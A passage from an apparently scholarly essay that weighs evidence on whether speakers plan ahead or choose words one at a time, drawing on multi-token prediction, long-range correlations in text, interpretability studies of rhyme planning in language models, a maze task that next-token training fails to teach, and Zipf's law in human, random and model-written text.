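| 3 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.99 |

Ten places ahead, prediction is barely better than a coin toss. Yet the chain has the same statistics in reverse. The string AAAB has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, and its reverse, BAAA, has the same probability, 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9. Every string is as probable as its reverse, because reversing a string does not change how many switches it contains. A file written from the last symbol to the first would therefore show the same decline in prediction, and nobody could tell from the file which end was written first.

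A writer could also plan the file by filling in every second symbol first, switching with probability 0.18 from one to the next, and then going back to fill the gaps. Between two As she would write A with probability 0.81 / 0.82, or about 99 per cent, and between an A and a B she would toss a coin. The result would again be statistically identical to the original chain, even though she fixed half of the symbols before choosing the rest.

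We should therefore expect prediction to get worse further ahead whether speakers choose each word from the preceding ones or work from a plan, so this pattern doesn't favor either account (the likelihood ratio is 1).

### How quickly the decline sets in

An ordinary language model gives probabilities only for the next token. Researchers study how predictable later tokens are by training a model to predict several tokens at once or by trying to decode later tokens from an ordinary model's internal activity.

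Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues took the first approach in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024). Their models have a shared body and several small networks called output heads. From the same point in the text, one head predicts the next token, another predicts the token after that, and so on. No head has access to the others' predictions.

The extra heads can speed up generation by drafting the next few tokens. The program keeps the draft up to the first token that differs from what the next-token head would have produced. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it kept an average of 2.5 out of three drafted tokens when generating code, which tripled the speed. On ordinary text, generation was 2.7 times as fast. So the next few tokens are often quite predictable, but these figures measure agreement with the model's own later output, not how well the heads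 predict human writing.

The Chinese company DeepSeek built a version of multi-token prediction into its V3 model in 2024, and researchers are still refining the method, as in *LightMTP* (2026). Besides increasing speed, the method can improve performance. In Gloeckle and colleagues' experiments, a 13-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 12 per cent more problems on one programming benchmark and 17 per cent more on another than a comparable next-token model. However, small models did worse with this training than with next-token training, and the results on ordinary language were mixed. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict four tokens wrote better summaries but did slightly worse on multiple-choice tests.

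Gloeckle and colleagues offer an explanation that also clarifies what the decline measures. Call the next token X and the one after it Y. Their mutual information, I(X;Y), is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. Leaving the earlier context out of the notation,

H(X) = H(X | Y) + I(X;Y)

H(X) + H(Y) = H(X | Y) + 2 I(X;Y) + H(Y | X)

A next-token model trains on the first quantity and a two-token model on the second, which counts the shared information twice, so multi-token training puts more weight on tokens that affect what follows. In an illustrative count for a model that predicts n tokens at a time, a token at which the text could go several ways gets a weight of n(n + 1)/2, while an inconsequential token gets n. With four tokens, the weights are 10 and 4.

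The size of the decline is the same mutual information, I(X;Y), because that is exactly how much harder Y is to predict without seeing X. In the two-symbol chain it is 0.68 − 0.47 = 0.21 bits. Mutual information is symmetrical, meaning that X gives as much information about Y as Y gives about X. The drop from one place ahead to two therefore measures how strongly neighbouring words depend on each other, regardless of direction.

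The second approach uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's internal activity. *Future Lens*, a 2023 study by Koyena Pal and colleagues, used probes to show that ordinary next-token models carry some information about the tokens after the next one. Gloeckle and colleagues note that these models carry less of it than models trained to predict those later tokens.

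Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, measured how far ahead this information reaches in general text. They had three large open models continue passages from a standard collection and trained probes to predict which token each model would write k places later. The probes' accuracy fell steadily as k increased, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than guessing from word frequencies alone. The probes were linear and trained on a thousand passages, so they could have missed information that the models store in a more complicated form. Still, when the models write ordinary prose, they do not seem to store the wording of the coming sentence in an easily readable form.

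### What the shape of the decline reveals

Every stationary text satisfies the inequality, but dependence between words can fade at very different rates. In the two-symbol chain, the correlation between symbols k places apart (the probability that they match minus the probability that they differ) is 0.8 to the power k, so it falls exponentially. It is 0.11 after ten steps and practically zero after a hundred. Correlation generally falls exponentially in simple Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it.

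Dependence can last much longer in a hierarchy. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) studies artificial languages generated from the top of a tree down. One symbol at the top has several children, each of those has children of its own, and only the bottom row appears as text. The upper levels stand for things like topics and grammatical structure, which shape the words. In one version, each child copies its parent with a certain probability and otherwise takes a symbol at random.

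Suppose every parent has two children and the probability of copying is 0.9. Two bottom symbols with the same parent have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If their nearest common ancestor is two levels up, the correlation is 0.81². Each further level multiplies the correlation by 0.81 but doubles the length of the text below the ancestor. Symbols in opposite halves of a block of 1,024 are on average 512 places apart, but their common ancestor is only ten levels up, so their correlation is 0.81¹⁰, or 0.12. This is about the same as the correlation across ten places in the chain.

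The correlation falls by about the same factor each time the distance doubles, which makes the decline a power law. In 2017 the physicists Henry Lin and Max Tegmark argued that hierarchical grammars can produce such power laws, unlike simple Markov chains. Human writing is more like the output of a hierarchical grammar than that of a Markov chain in this respect. Researchers have reported power-law correlations in texts since the late 1980s, and *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) found them in Wikipedia and in books published before 1919.

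Chen and colleagues, however, warn against inferring too much from pairs of words. In a text that repeats one randomly chosen word forever, any two positions match perfectly however far apart they are, which looks like a very long-range dependence. But a writer only has to copy the previous word to produce this text, so it is a Markov chain, though one in which the first word determines all the others. They argue that a better measure is how much information the first half of a passage shares with the second. In the repetitive text, this never exceeds the identity of one word, however long the passage is. In natural language, it keeps growing, roughly as a power of the passage's length. Chen and colleagues estimated it over thousands of tokens using the probabilities of Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model from Meta.

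This growth constrains any person or model that generates text. If the first half can influence the second only through a memory, that memory must be large enough to hold the information the halves share. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for autoregressive models. A transformer meets the requirement automatically because it keeps a record for every earlier token. Models that compress the past into a fixed-size memory need a larger memory for longer texts.

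These findings rule out the idea that speakers and writers choose each word from only a short, fixed stretch of preceding words. Barenholtz doesn't propose this, since he insists that the process must be non-Markovian. They don't show what the longer memory contains, which could be a record of the words already used, a topic, an intention or an outline of the whole passage. The findings also come from encyclopedia articles and published books, whose authors could reread and revise, so people may have to remember less in conversation than the findings suggest.

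Gaitonde and colleagues show that a left-to-right generator needs little memory to follow an outline. In another of their languages, the symbols are colours arranged in a tree, and each must differ from its parent. A generator that can use only a limited stretch of its recent output almost always produces a sequence that could not be the bottom row of any correctly coloured tree. The researchers compare this to a computer program whose functions each compile but which fails as a whole. Yet a generator with a small working memory can reproduce the language exactly, and that memory only has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. For example, a tree with four branches at each point and 4,096 symbols in its bottom row has six levels above that row, and the generator can store its current place in each of them.

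So a process can write strictly from left to right and still follow a structure it never writes down. When Gaitonde and colleagues trained transformers to produce notes about this structure as extra tokens, their output matched the true language with a much shorter context. This suggests that long-range structure in human text reflects some kind of memory above the level of recent words. Such memory is compatible with both choosing words in order and having a plan.

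Text written by models does not always share this structure. In *States of LLM-Generated Texts and Phase Transitions Between Them*, Mikhaylovskiy (2025) had two small models continue the opening of *Moby-Dick* at different temperatures, a setting that determines how often a model picks less probable tokens. At low temperatures the text got stuck in loops, and at high ones it turned to gibberish. In between, correlations followed a power law up to distances of about 2,000 words and fell exponentially beyond that. People's writing and these models' writing therefore differ at long range. But the models were far weaker than today's, and the exponential drop is better evidence about their memory than about the order in which they choose words.

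### How a model can prepare a rhyme

An autoregressive model produces one token at a time, but it can prepare for later tokens as it does so. At each token, a transformer computes internal activations that it can use when it generates later tokens. What it computes at the end of one line of verse can therefore affect how the next line ends.

Predicting the next word well can even require anticipating later ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poet will end a line with "rabbit" with probability 0.6 and with "habit" with probability 0.4. The next word is "like" in half of the lines that end with "rabbit" and in a tenth of those that end with "habit". The correct probability of "like" is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. A model can only get this right if it somehow takes the possible endings into account. Training on text by people who planned their lines therefore rewards a model for anticipating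 how such lines end.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for signs of planning ahead in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much planning and chose a rhyme only near the end of the line.

To follow the computations, the researchers trained a second network, a transcoder, to break the model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The last word changed, and the comparison with "like" also disappeared.

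The researchers could also insert a word that did not fit the rhyme, such as "green". In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time, as Jacopin recounts in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026). In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line break. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the transcoder failed to detect a plan or the model did not make one.

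This experiment is stronger evidence of planning than a successful probe. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could predict the future output of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though writing that sequence takes no planning. They apply this criticism to a 2025 study by Zhichen Dong and colleagues, who found information about the coming response in models' internal activity while the models processed a request for a story. Such information may be present without the model using it.

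Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, which they call forward planning. The representation must also cause the model to write a lead-up that suits the word, which they call backward planning. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" by the time it reads "Texas", but it would write "is" anyway, so the lead-up involves no planning.

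They then tested five models from the Qwen-3 family on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. Suppressing the features for "accountant" made the model worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them where a model had failed made it better, so planning the next word measurably affects the word before it.

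Rhyming couplets gave weaker evidence of planning. The Qwen models typically started the second line with little preparation. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active, and the model retrieved the sound it had to match from the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The rest of the second line also changed, but it led up to the new rhyme no better than the original line did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

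Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, are more optimistic. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters by adding a steering vector, the average difference in internal activity between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another. One model continued a line about freedom and a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards a different rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check whether the words before the rhyme suited it, they removed the first line and the final word and had the model complete what was left. The model supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and about as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning exists in all the models they tested, including the smallest.

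The two studies measured the lead-up differently, which may explain part of their disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen were still steering the model towards the new rhyme when they tested whether the new line favoured it, and strong steering could hide a modest contribution from the line itself. Another difficulty is that in all 23 models the steering changed how the model represented the last word of the first line, which is a bit like changing the word itself. A model that only looks back at "wing" when it needs a rhyme would also write a different line if "wing" had been "night".

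The line break is a better place to look because it has no sound of its own, so any information about the rhyme there must come from the model. Ma and Rui found that probes could read the coming rhyme from the line break, and could do so better in larger models. They then replaced the activity at that point with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other poem's rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts, though with only five pairs of poems the uncertainty runs from 48 to 78 per cent. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect. Those models used the rhyming word itself instead of the readable information at the line break, which is the kind of case Hanna and Ameisen had warned about.

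Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Maar and colleagues likewise found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in two Gemma models. Size alone doesn't explain this, because one of those Gemma models has 9 billion parameters and the Llama model that showed no effect has 70 billion.

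Jacopin tried Anthropic's intervention on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and could not reproduce planning at the line break. Inserting a word there made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. Replacing all the activity at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin used simpler transcoders and a different way of finding features, and treats the result as limiting where the original finding applies rather than refuting it.

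Autoregressive models therefore do plan ahead sometimes, depending on the model and the task. Even one clear case is enough to show that a system can produce words in order and still prepare later ones in advance. Claude 3.5 Haiku writes one token at a time, but in the carrot poem it had a likely ending available before it started the line. To find out how far ahead people plan, we need experiments on speakers.

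The results also weaken the argument from the models' success. If next-token predictors write good verse partly by preparing later words, their fluency is no evidence that language can be produced without preparation. Barenholtz allows for some foresight, but that is hard to reconcile with his claim that speakers begin sentences without knowing how they will end.

### A planning task that next-token training fails to teach

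Whether a model can plan also depends on how it was trained. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) distinguishes autoregressive generation from teacher forcing, two processes that people often confuse. In autoregressive generation, the model adds each token to its own earlier output. In teacher forcing, the usual training method, the model predicts each token of an existing text from the correct tokens before it, even if it would have written different ones.

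A common criticism of autoregressive writing is that errors accumulate. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has about an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one error. Bachmann and Nagarajan regard this as a failure to carry out a plan, one that a program could reduce by checking the output and backtracking. They are more concerned that teacher forcing may prevent a model from learning to plan at all.

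Their test is a simple maze with several separate paths from one starting point. One path might run 7, 3, 12, 40 and another 7, 25, 8, 16. The model receives a shuffled list of the links between neighbouring numbers, along with the start (7) and a goal (say 16), and has to write the path between them, here 7, 25, 8, 16. The path is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, since only 8 leads to 16, only 25 leads to 8, and only 7 leads to 25. The first step is hard for a model working forwards, because it has to choose between 3 and 25 before it has written anything that would help.

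With teacher forcing, the model is given the correct 25 when it has to predict 8, so it only needs to find the link that starts with 25. The same shortcut works for every later number. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, predicting the later numbers no longer helps it learn to find the goal. Only the first step still requires the real solution, and the model has to learn that whole chain of backward steps from a single right-or-wrong signal.

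The models never learned it. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, on 200,000 examples until the models fitted the data perfectly. On new mazes of the same shape, the models chose the right path no more often than chance, about half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers put a model on a wrong path, it almost always followed that path to the end, as expected if it had learned the shortcut.

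Two changes to the training helped. When the models learned to write the path from goal to start, even those trained from scratch solved the task, because each step was then a simple lookup. The second change was to hide the correct earlier numbers, so the model had to predict the whole path from the maze alone. This was usually too hard to learn, but it worked on some of the easier mazes, where the model became accurate on the later numbers first. This order suggests that it had found the backward solution by itself.

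Later studies mostly confirm that the training method causes the failure, but do not settle how general the failure is. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that hiding the earlier numbers does not work consistently. In *The Factorization Curse* (2024), a model trained to fill in randomly hidden tokens from the remaining ones solved the task reliably. Some models with no fixed writing order share this advantage. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) adds that an ordinary left-to-right model can represent the solution, though whether it could learn that solution through teacher forcing was still unknown at the time.

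Today's language models might still solve such mazes by writing out their reasoning. A model could first list the path backwards and then copy it forwards, which takes only simple lookups. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept this and note that their task leaves no room for such working before the first number. They suspect that similar problems arise in writing stories. A writer may have to decide a character's history before writing the conflict it explains, although the reader meets the conflict first. A model could learn to write plausible resolutions from the preceding text without learning to set them up. They did not test this conjecture.

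This matters for Barenholtz's suggestion that people learn language by predicting each word as they hear it. A listener is much like a model under teacher forcing, because the speaker supplies the correct next word whether or not the listener expected it. Hanna and Ameisen similarly point out that during training, a model that fails to anticipate "accountant" still receives the correct "an" before it and can carry on. They suggest that models face more pressure to plan when they learn from the consequences of their own output, as in reinforcement learning, where a model is scored on a complete answer it has written. Children also learn by speaking, and when they start a sentence badly, they have to finish it or start again. Even if listening taught people to predict the next word, they could have learned to plan from talking.

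## Zipf's law in human text, model output and random typing

Zipf's law is the third statistical fact on Barenholtz's list, and he considers it "well accounted for by generative prediction". A program that predicts words can reproduce the law, but so can random typing.

### What the law states and where it fails

Count every word in a large text and rank the words from most to least frequent. According to Zipf's law, the frequency f of the word at rank r is roughly

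f(r) = C / r^α, with α close to 1

where C is a constant that depends on the text. In the collection of texts used in *Who’s afraid of George Kingsley Zipf?*, "the" occurs almost 70,000 times and "of", the second most frequent word, just over 36,000 times. The law predicts about 35,000 for "of". On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the law is a straight line with a slope of −α, and the top 1,000 words in this collection give a slope of −0.98. George Kingsley Zipf made the law famous in the 1930s and 1940s. As *Zipf’s, Heaps’ and Taylor’s Laws* recounts, Jean-Baptiste Estoup, the general secretary of a French institute of stenography, had noticed the regularity before him.

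The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot improved the fit in 1953 by adding a constant β, about 2.7, to the rank:

f(r) = C / (r + β)^α

This flattens the top of the curve and leaves the rest almost unchanged. With α = 1, the second-ranked word should now occur 79 per cent as often as the first (3.7 / 4.7) instead of 50 per cent, while the 2,000th word occurs about half as often as the 1,000th in either version. The change helps because the most frequent words are usually less frequent than the original law predicts, as *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* notes. It doesn't always help, though. In the collection above, "of" occurs about 52 per cent as often as "the", which is much closer to the original law's 50 per cent.

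Zipf's law also fits rare words poorly. Far down the ranking, frequency falls more steeply, with an exponent above 2. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) tested three versions of the law on more than 30,000 English texts from the online library Project Gutenberg. The best version passed a standard statistical test for just over 40 per cent of them.

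*Zipf's word frequency law in natural language* (Piantadosi, 2014) points out that the usual graph also makes the law look tidier than it is. Researchers normally take a word's rank and its frequency from the same count. Even if all words were equally likely, some would come up more often than others by chance, and ranking them would produce a falling curve. Piantadosi avoided this by randomly splitting each word's occurrences in two, using one part for the rank and the other for the frequency. In a large collection of American English, the curve still followed Mandelbrot's formula closely, but it had systematic bumps, even among the 25 most frequent words, that no simple formula is likely to capture.

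### What happens when someone shuffles a book

Shuffling the words of a novel, reversing their order or sorting them alphabetically does not change how often each word occurs, so the frequency curve stays the same. Zipf's law therefore contains no information about the order of words in a finished text, let alone the order in which the author chose them.

The order in which people choose words could affect which words they use. Someone who always started with the verb might use a different vocabulary from someone who always started with the subject, but Zipf's law gives us no reason to expect one order rather than the other. By the chain rule, a process that writes backwards or fills in gaps can produce exactly the same texts, with the same probabilities, as one that writes forwards. Zipf's law would be evidence for word-by-word production only if we had some reason to expect the alternatives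 to produce a different curve.

Some other regularities depend on word order, such as long-range dependence between words and the uneven way words cluster in a text. *Taylor's Law for Human Linguistic Sequences* (Kobayashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2018) measured this clustering in over 1,100 texts in 14 languages. Barenholtz draws the same distinction in his own paper, *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026). He measured how much earlier text helps a language model predict later words, then subtracted the help that the same words give when scrambled. The remainder reflects only how the words are arranged, and it shrank roughly in inverse proportion to distance from the earlier text. Zipf's law would be the same in the original and the scrambled text, so this method excludes it by design.

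### How a monkey obeys Zipf's law

In *Some Effects of Intermittent Silence*, Miller (1957) imagined a monkey at a typewriter with M letter keys and a space bar. The monkey hits the space bar with probability p, never twice in a row, and otherwise hits a letter at random. A "word" is any string of letters between two spaces.

After the first letter of a word, each further keystroke either ends the word, with probability p, or adds a letter, with probability 1 − p. The probability that a word has i letters is therefore p(1 − p)^(i−1). There are M^i possible words of that length, all equally likely, so each one has probability

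P = p(1 − p)^(i−1) / M^i

With 26 letters and p = 0.18, roughly the value for English, the shortest words come out as follows:

| Letters | Possible words | Ranks | Probability of each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 1 to 26 | 1 in 144 |
| 2 | 676 | 27 to 702 | 1 in 4,580 |
| 3 | 17,576 | 703 to 18,278 | 1 in 145,000 |

With each extra letter, there are about 26 times as many possible words, so their rank numbers rise by about the same factor. Each word also becomes 26 / 0.82, or about 32, times less likely. Probability is therefore roughly inversely proportional to rank, as Zipf's law states.

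To get the exponent, note that the typical rank r of a word with i letters is roughly proportional to M^i, so i is roughly ln r / ln M plus a constant. The probability of the word is proportional to ((1 − p) / M)^i. Substituting for i gives

P ∝ r^(−α), with α = 1 − ln(1 − p) / ln M

For the monkey's typewriter, ln 0.82 is −0.198 and ln 26 is 3.258, so α = 1 + 0.198 / 3.258 = 1.06. The exponent hardly depends on the size of the alphabet. It is 1.18 with only three letters and approaches 1 as letters are added. Unequal letter probabilities also give an exponent close to 1 under broad conditions, provided the alphabet is large. Miller concluded that there is nothing amazing about people following the law, since monkeys do so "about as well as we do".

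The monkey types from left to right, but apart from the rule about spaces, each keystroke doesn't depend on the earlier ones. The word frequencies would follow the same law if it typed every line from right to left. Since Zipf's law appears even here, its presence doesn't show that a text was generated from context.

Piantadosi split real English text at the letter "e" instead of at spaces, and the resulting nonsense strings also had a near-Zipfian distribution.

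Random typing is still a poor description of real books. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg (2010), in *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution*, compared ten English texts, from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to *Ulysses*, with random texts containing the same number of words. They tried several kinds of random typing, including one in which each letter was as likely to be typed as it was to appear in the book. For each book and each kind of typing, they compared the number of different words, the average rank of the words, and the spread of the ranks. The smallest difference between a book and its random counterparts was more than 36 standard deviations.

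The random curves fell in steps when all letters were equally likely, because words of the same length were then equally likely too. Even with realistic letter frequencies, the random texts contained far too many different words. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg attribute this to writers taking words from a vocabulary they already know, while random typing keeps producing new ones.

This is a good reason to reject random typing as an explanation of human word frequencies. But it gives little support to Barenholtz's argument, which appeals to the approximate law rather than the precise curve of any book. Random typing can show that an approximate law is easy to produce even if it doesn't resemble human writing.

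### Reuse, effort and mixtures

The economist Herbert Simon proposed a more lifelike process in 1955. His imaginary writer adds a new word with a fixed probability a, and otherwise repeats a word picked at random from the text so far. The more often a word has appeared, the more likely it is to be repeated. If a is 0.1 and a word accounts for 50 of the first 1,000 words, it has a 4.5 per cent chance of coming next (0.9 × 50 / 1,000).

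On average, a word that first appears at position s will have occurred about (t / s)^(1−a) times by position t. If a is 0.1, a word introduced at position 1,000 of a 100,000-word text would occur about 63 times, and one introduced at position 10,000 about 8 times. By position s the writer has used about a × s different words, and older words tend to be more frequent, so the rank r of a word introduced there will end up close to a × s. Its frequency is therefore roughly proportional to 1 / r^(1−a), which is Zipf's law with an exponent of 0.9 when a is 0.1.

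Of the rival explanations, this one is the closest to Barenholtz's theory, because each word depends on the text so far. But it uses only how often each word has occurred, so it ignores the sentence in progress and would produce incoherent text. Piantadosi adds that words probably recur because the topic stays the same, not because people like repeating themselves. A speaker who has planned a whole speech about whales will also say "whale" repeatedly.

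An experiment by Piantadosi suggests that reuse plays some part. He asked 25 people to write at least 2,000 words about eight creatures that emerge from a crashed alien spaceship, including a Wug, a Plit and a Blicket. The prompt gave no reason to prefer one creature to another, and the names had no history in the language. The names' frequencies still followed a near-Zipfian distribution when averaged over the participants. Piantadosi acknowledges that averaging over so few people might have produced the pattern. He suspects that the pattern, if real, comes from how human memory works.

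Zipf thought the law reflected a compromise between speakers, who would save effort by using a few words for everything, and listeners, who would prefer a separate word for each meaning. In 2003, Ramon Ferrer i Cancho and Ricard Solé modeled this compromise mathematically, with a single number, λ, setting the balance between the two. The law appeared at λ = 0.41 but not at 0.3 or 0.5, and Piantadosi regards this need for fine tuning as a weakness. *The morphospace of language networks* adds that even at the right balance, a Zipfian distribution is only one possible outcome, and not the most common. Such a compromise would shape a vocabulary over generations, so it would not by itself explain how someone puts a sentence together.

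Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2016) give a more general explanation in *Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables*. They start by observing that, under Zipf's law, each tenfold range of ranks, from common words to rare ones, makes up a similar share of a text. If the word at rank r makes up 0.1 / r of a text, the words ranked 11 to 100 account for about 23 per cent of it, as do those ranked 101 to 1,000 and those ranked 1,001 to 10,000. Any process that spreads its output over such a wide range of frequencies will come close to the law.

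In symbols, let E be a word's surprisal based only on its overall frequency, ignoring its context. Aitchison and colleagues prove that

ln r = E + ln Q(E)

where Q is a smoothed version of the distribution of E over all the words of a text. If Q is constant, ln r equals E plus a constant, which is Zipf's law exactly. If Q varies only moderately while E covers a wide range, the law holds approximately.

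Mixing different kinds of words can produce such a wide range. English has few conjunctions, all of them common, and a great many nouns, most of them rare. Aitchison and colleagues found that the law holds for all parts of speech combined but not for most of them separately, with verbs a partial exception. A word's part of speech accounted for 58 per cent of the variance in E. Random typing works similarly, with word length as the hidden variable. If all letters are equally likely, so are all three-letter words, and the law appears only when words of different lengths are combined.

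Piantadosi, in contrast, found fairly Zipfian curves within single parts of speech. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because he let both constants in Mandelbrot's formula vary between classes, while Aitchison and colleagues looked for a slope of −1. Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf's law*, similarly argues that the law arises because word classes differ in size and words differ in how specific their meanings are. In his computer model, neither difference was enough on its own.

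### Does next-word generation predict the law?

Piantadosi concludes that deriving Zipf's law is extremely weak evidence for any one explanation, because so many explanations can derive it. He wants theorists to test their assumptions separately and make new predictions about word frequencies.

He also lists findings that an explanation should cover, including that meaning strongly influences word frequency. Across 17 languages, the frequencies of basic words such as "mother" in one language accounted on average for 53 per cent of the variation in their frequencies in another. In English, Russian and Italian, the frequency of a number word falls roughly with the square of the number, so "six" is about a quarter as common as "three". The names of months, planets and chemical elements also have near-Zipfian frequencies, although nature largely dictates what there is to name.

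These findings make sense if people need to talk about some things more often than others. A speaker who starts from a message would produce such frequencies directly. A speaker who chose each word from the preceding ones could also produce them, having learned from other people's speech how often each word occurs. We therefore can't tell from these findings which method people use.

Generating text one word at a time does not determine how often each word appears. A program that chooses every word by rolling a fair die works this way, and so does one that recites the alphabet over and over. Both use all their words equally often. Word frequencies depend on the probabilities the program uses to choose each word, and the left-to-right order doesn't determine those probabilities.

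If the probabilities come from listening to other people, Barenholtz's theory may explain how Zipf's law survives from one generation to the next, but not where it came from. Children who learned to predict a language would pass on its word frequencies, even if all its words were equally common. To explain the law's origin, Barenholtz would have to add something, such as reuse, limits on memory or the things people need to talk about, and all of these apply equally to speakers who plan ahead. So far, then, Zipf's law is about as likely under his theory as under one in which speakers plan ahead, which means a likelihood ratio of about 1.

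### Word frequencies in text written by models

Language models can reproduce Zipf's law because their training rewards them for matching human word frequencies. Suppose "the" makes up 6 per cent of the training text but a model gives it an average probability of only 5 per cent. Making "the" slightly more probable everywhere would then lower the model's loss. When training has removed all such errors, the average probability of each token equals its frequency in the text. A model trained to predict the same text backward would learn the same frequencies, and so would a very crude model that chose each word without using the context.

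The same reasoning applies to languages that models invent. *Genlangs and Zipf's Law*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that languages made up by ChatGPT closely follow the law. A commenter replied that if these are only superficially altered versions of languages the model already knows, they would almost inevitably follow it.

Learning the right frequencies doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce them, however. When it writes, it continues its own text, and mistakes can accumulate. Its output also depends on the temperature, T: the higher it is, the more often the program picks unlikely tokens. Before each pick, the program raises every probability to the power 1 / T and then divides by the total so that they add up to 1 again. Here is the effect on a choice between three tokens:

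| Probability from the model (T = 1) | At T = 0.5 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

At T = 1 the program uses the probabilities exactly as the model learned them.

By 2021, researchers had found that how closely generated text matches the statistics of human language varies widely with the type of model and the method of picking tokens. Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *Zipf's and Heaps' Laws for Tokens and LLM-generated Texts*, examined how temperature affects the output of models with half a billion to 70 billion parameters. He first confirmed that Zipf's law holds for tokens as well as words in long human works in five languages, such as *Moby-Dick* and *War and Peace*. The average exponent was 0.98 for words and 1.01 for tokens. He then had each model write 40 to 50 texts of at least 24,000 tokens at each temperature, starting from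 a single random token.

The models' texts followed Zipf's law only within a narrow range of temperatures. Most base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions, fitted best at temperatures between 1.0 and 1.2, and about as well as human texts. As in his earlier experiment with the opening of *Moby-Dick*, low temperatures produced repetition and high temperatures produced gibberish. Three larger Llama models fitted best between 1.3 and 1.5, though less well than human writing. Training to follow instructions raised the best temperature, especially for Alibaba's Qwen models, probably because it makes the models' probabilities more concentrated. A model's size and starting text made little difference to the best temperature.

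All these models generate one token at a time at every temperature, but only some of the resulting texts follow Zipf's law, so left-to-right generation is not enough to produce it. For most base models, the law appears close to the temperature that leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, as one would expect if the models learned it from human text. A text can also have the right statistical pattern without making sense. Mikhaylovskiy found that smaller models at higher temperatures could produce gibberish that added new tokens at the same rate as human writing.

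These results suggest a test for Barenholtz's theory. If speakers draw each word from learned probabilities, they might have something like a temperature, and anything that changed it should make their word frequencies depart from Zipf's law in the same way as a model's do when its temperature changes. According to *The morphospace of language networks*, the Zipf exponent differs in young children, military jargon and people with impaired cognition. But such groups also talk about different things, so researchers would have to give everyone the same task. Even then, speakers who plan what they say might also vary their wording more on some occasions than on others, which would affect the frequencies in much the same way.

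Texts can also have matching word frequencies but differ in ways that depend on order. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) examines how often strings of characters recur. "Banana", for example, contains five two-letter strings (ba, an, na, an, na), two of which are repeats. In the novel *The Hermit of Far End*, some strings of nearly 60 characters occur more than once. When Tanaka-Ishii shuffled the text, the long repeats disappeared.

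Tanaka-Ishii collected 100 long texts from each of four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and compared them with human texts of similar length from Project Gutenberg. The study used repeated strings to estimate how quickly the variety of strings increases with their length. This rate varied considerably between individual human texts, but its average was about the same for texts of 35,000 characters as for texts of 600,000. The rate was higher for each newer model, and for GPT-5 it was much higher than for human writing. People apparently return to earlier wording in a way that these models do not.

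An older measure, which uses only the longest repeated string in each text, did not show this difference, as GPT-5's average was about the same as that of human writers. Tanaka-Ishii suggests that next-token training may cause the difference, but the study didn't test this, and all the models came from one company. If training is the cause, the finding is slight evidence against the idea that people produce text the way these models do.

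### What whales and finches add

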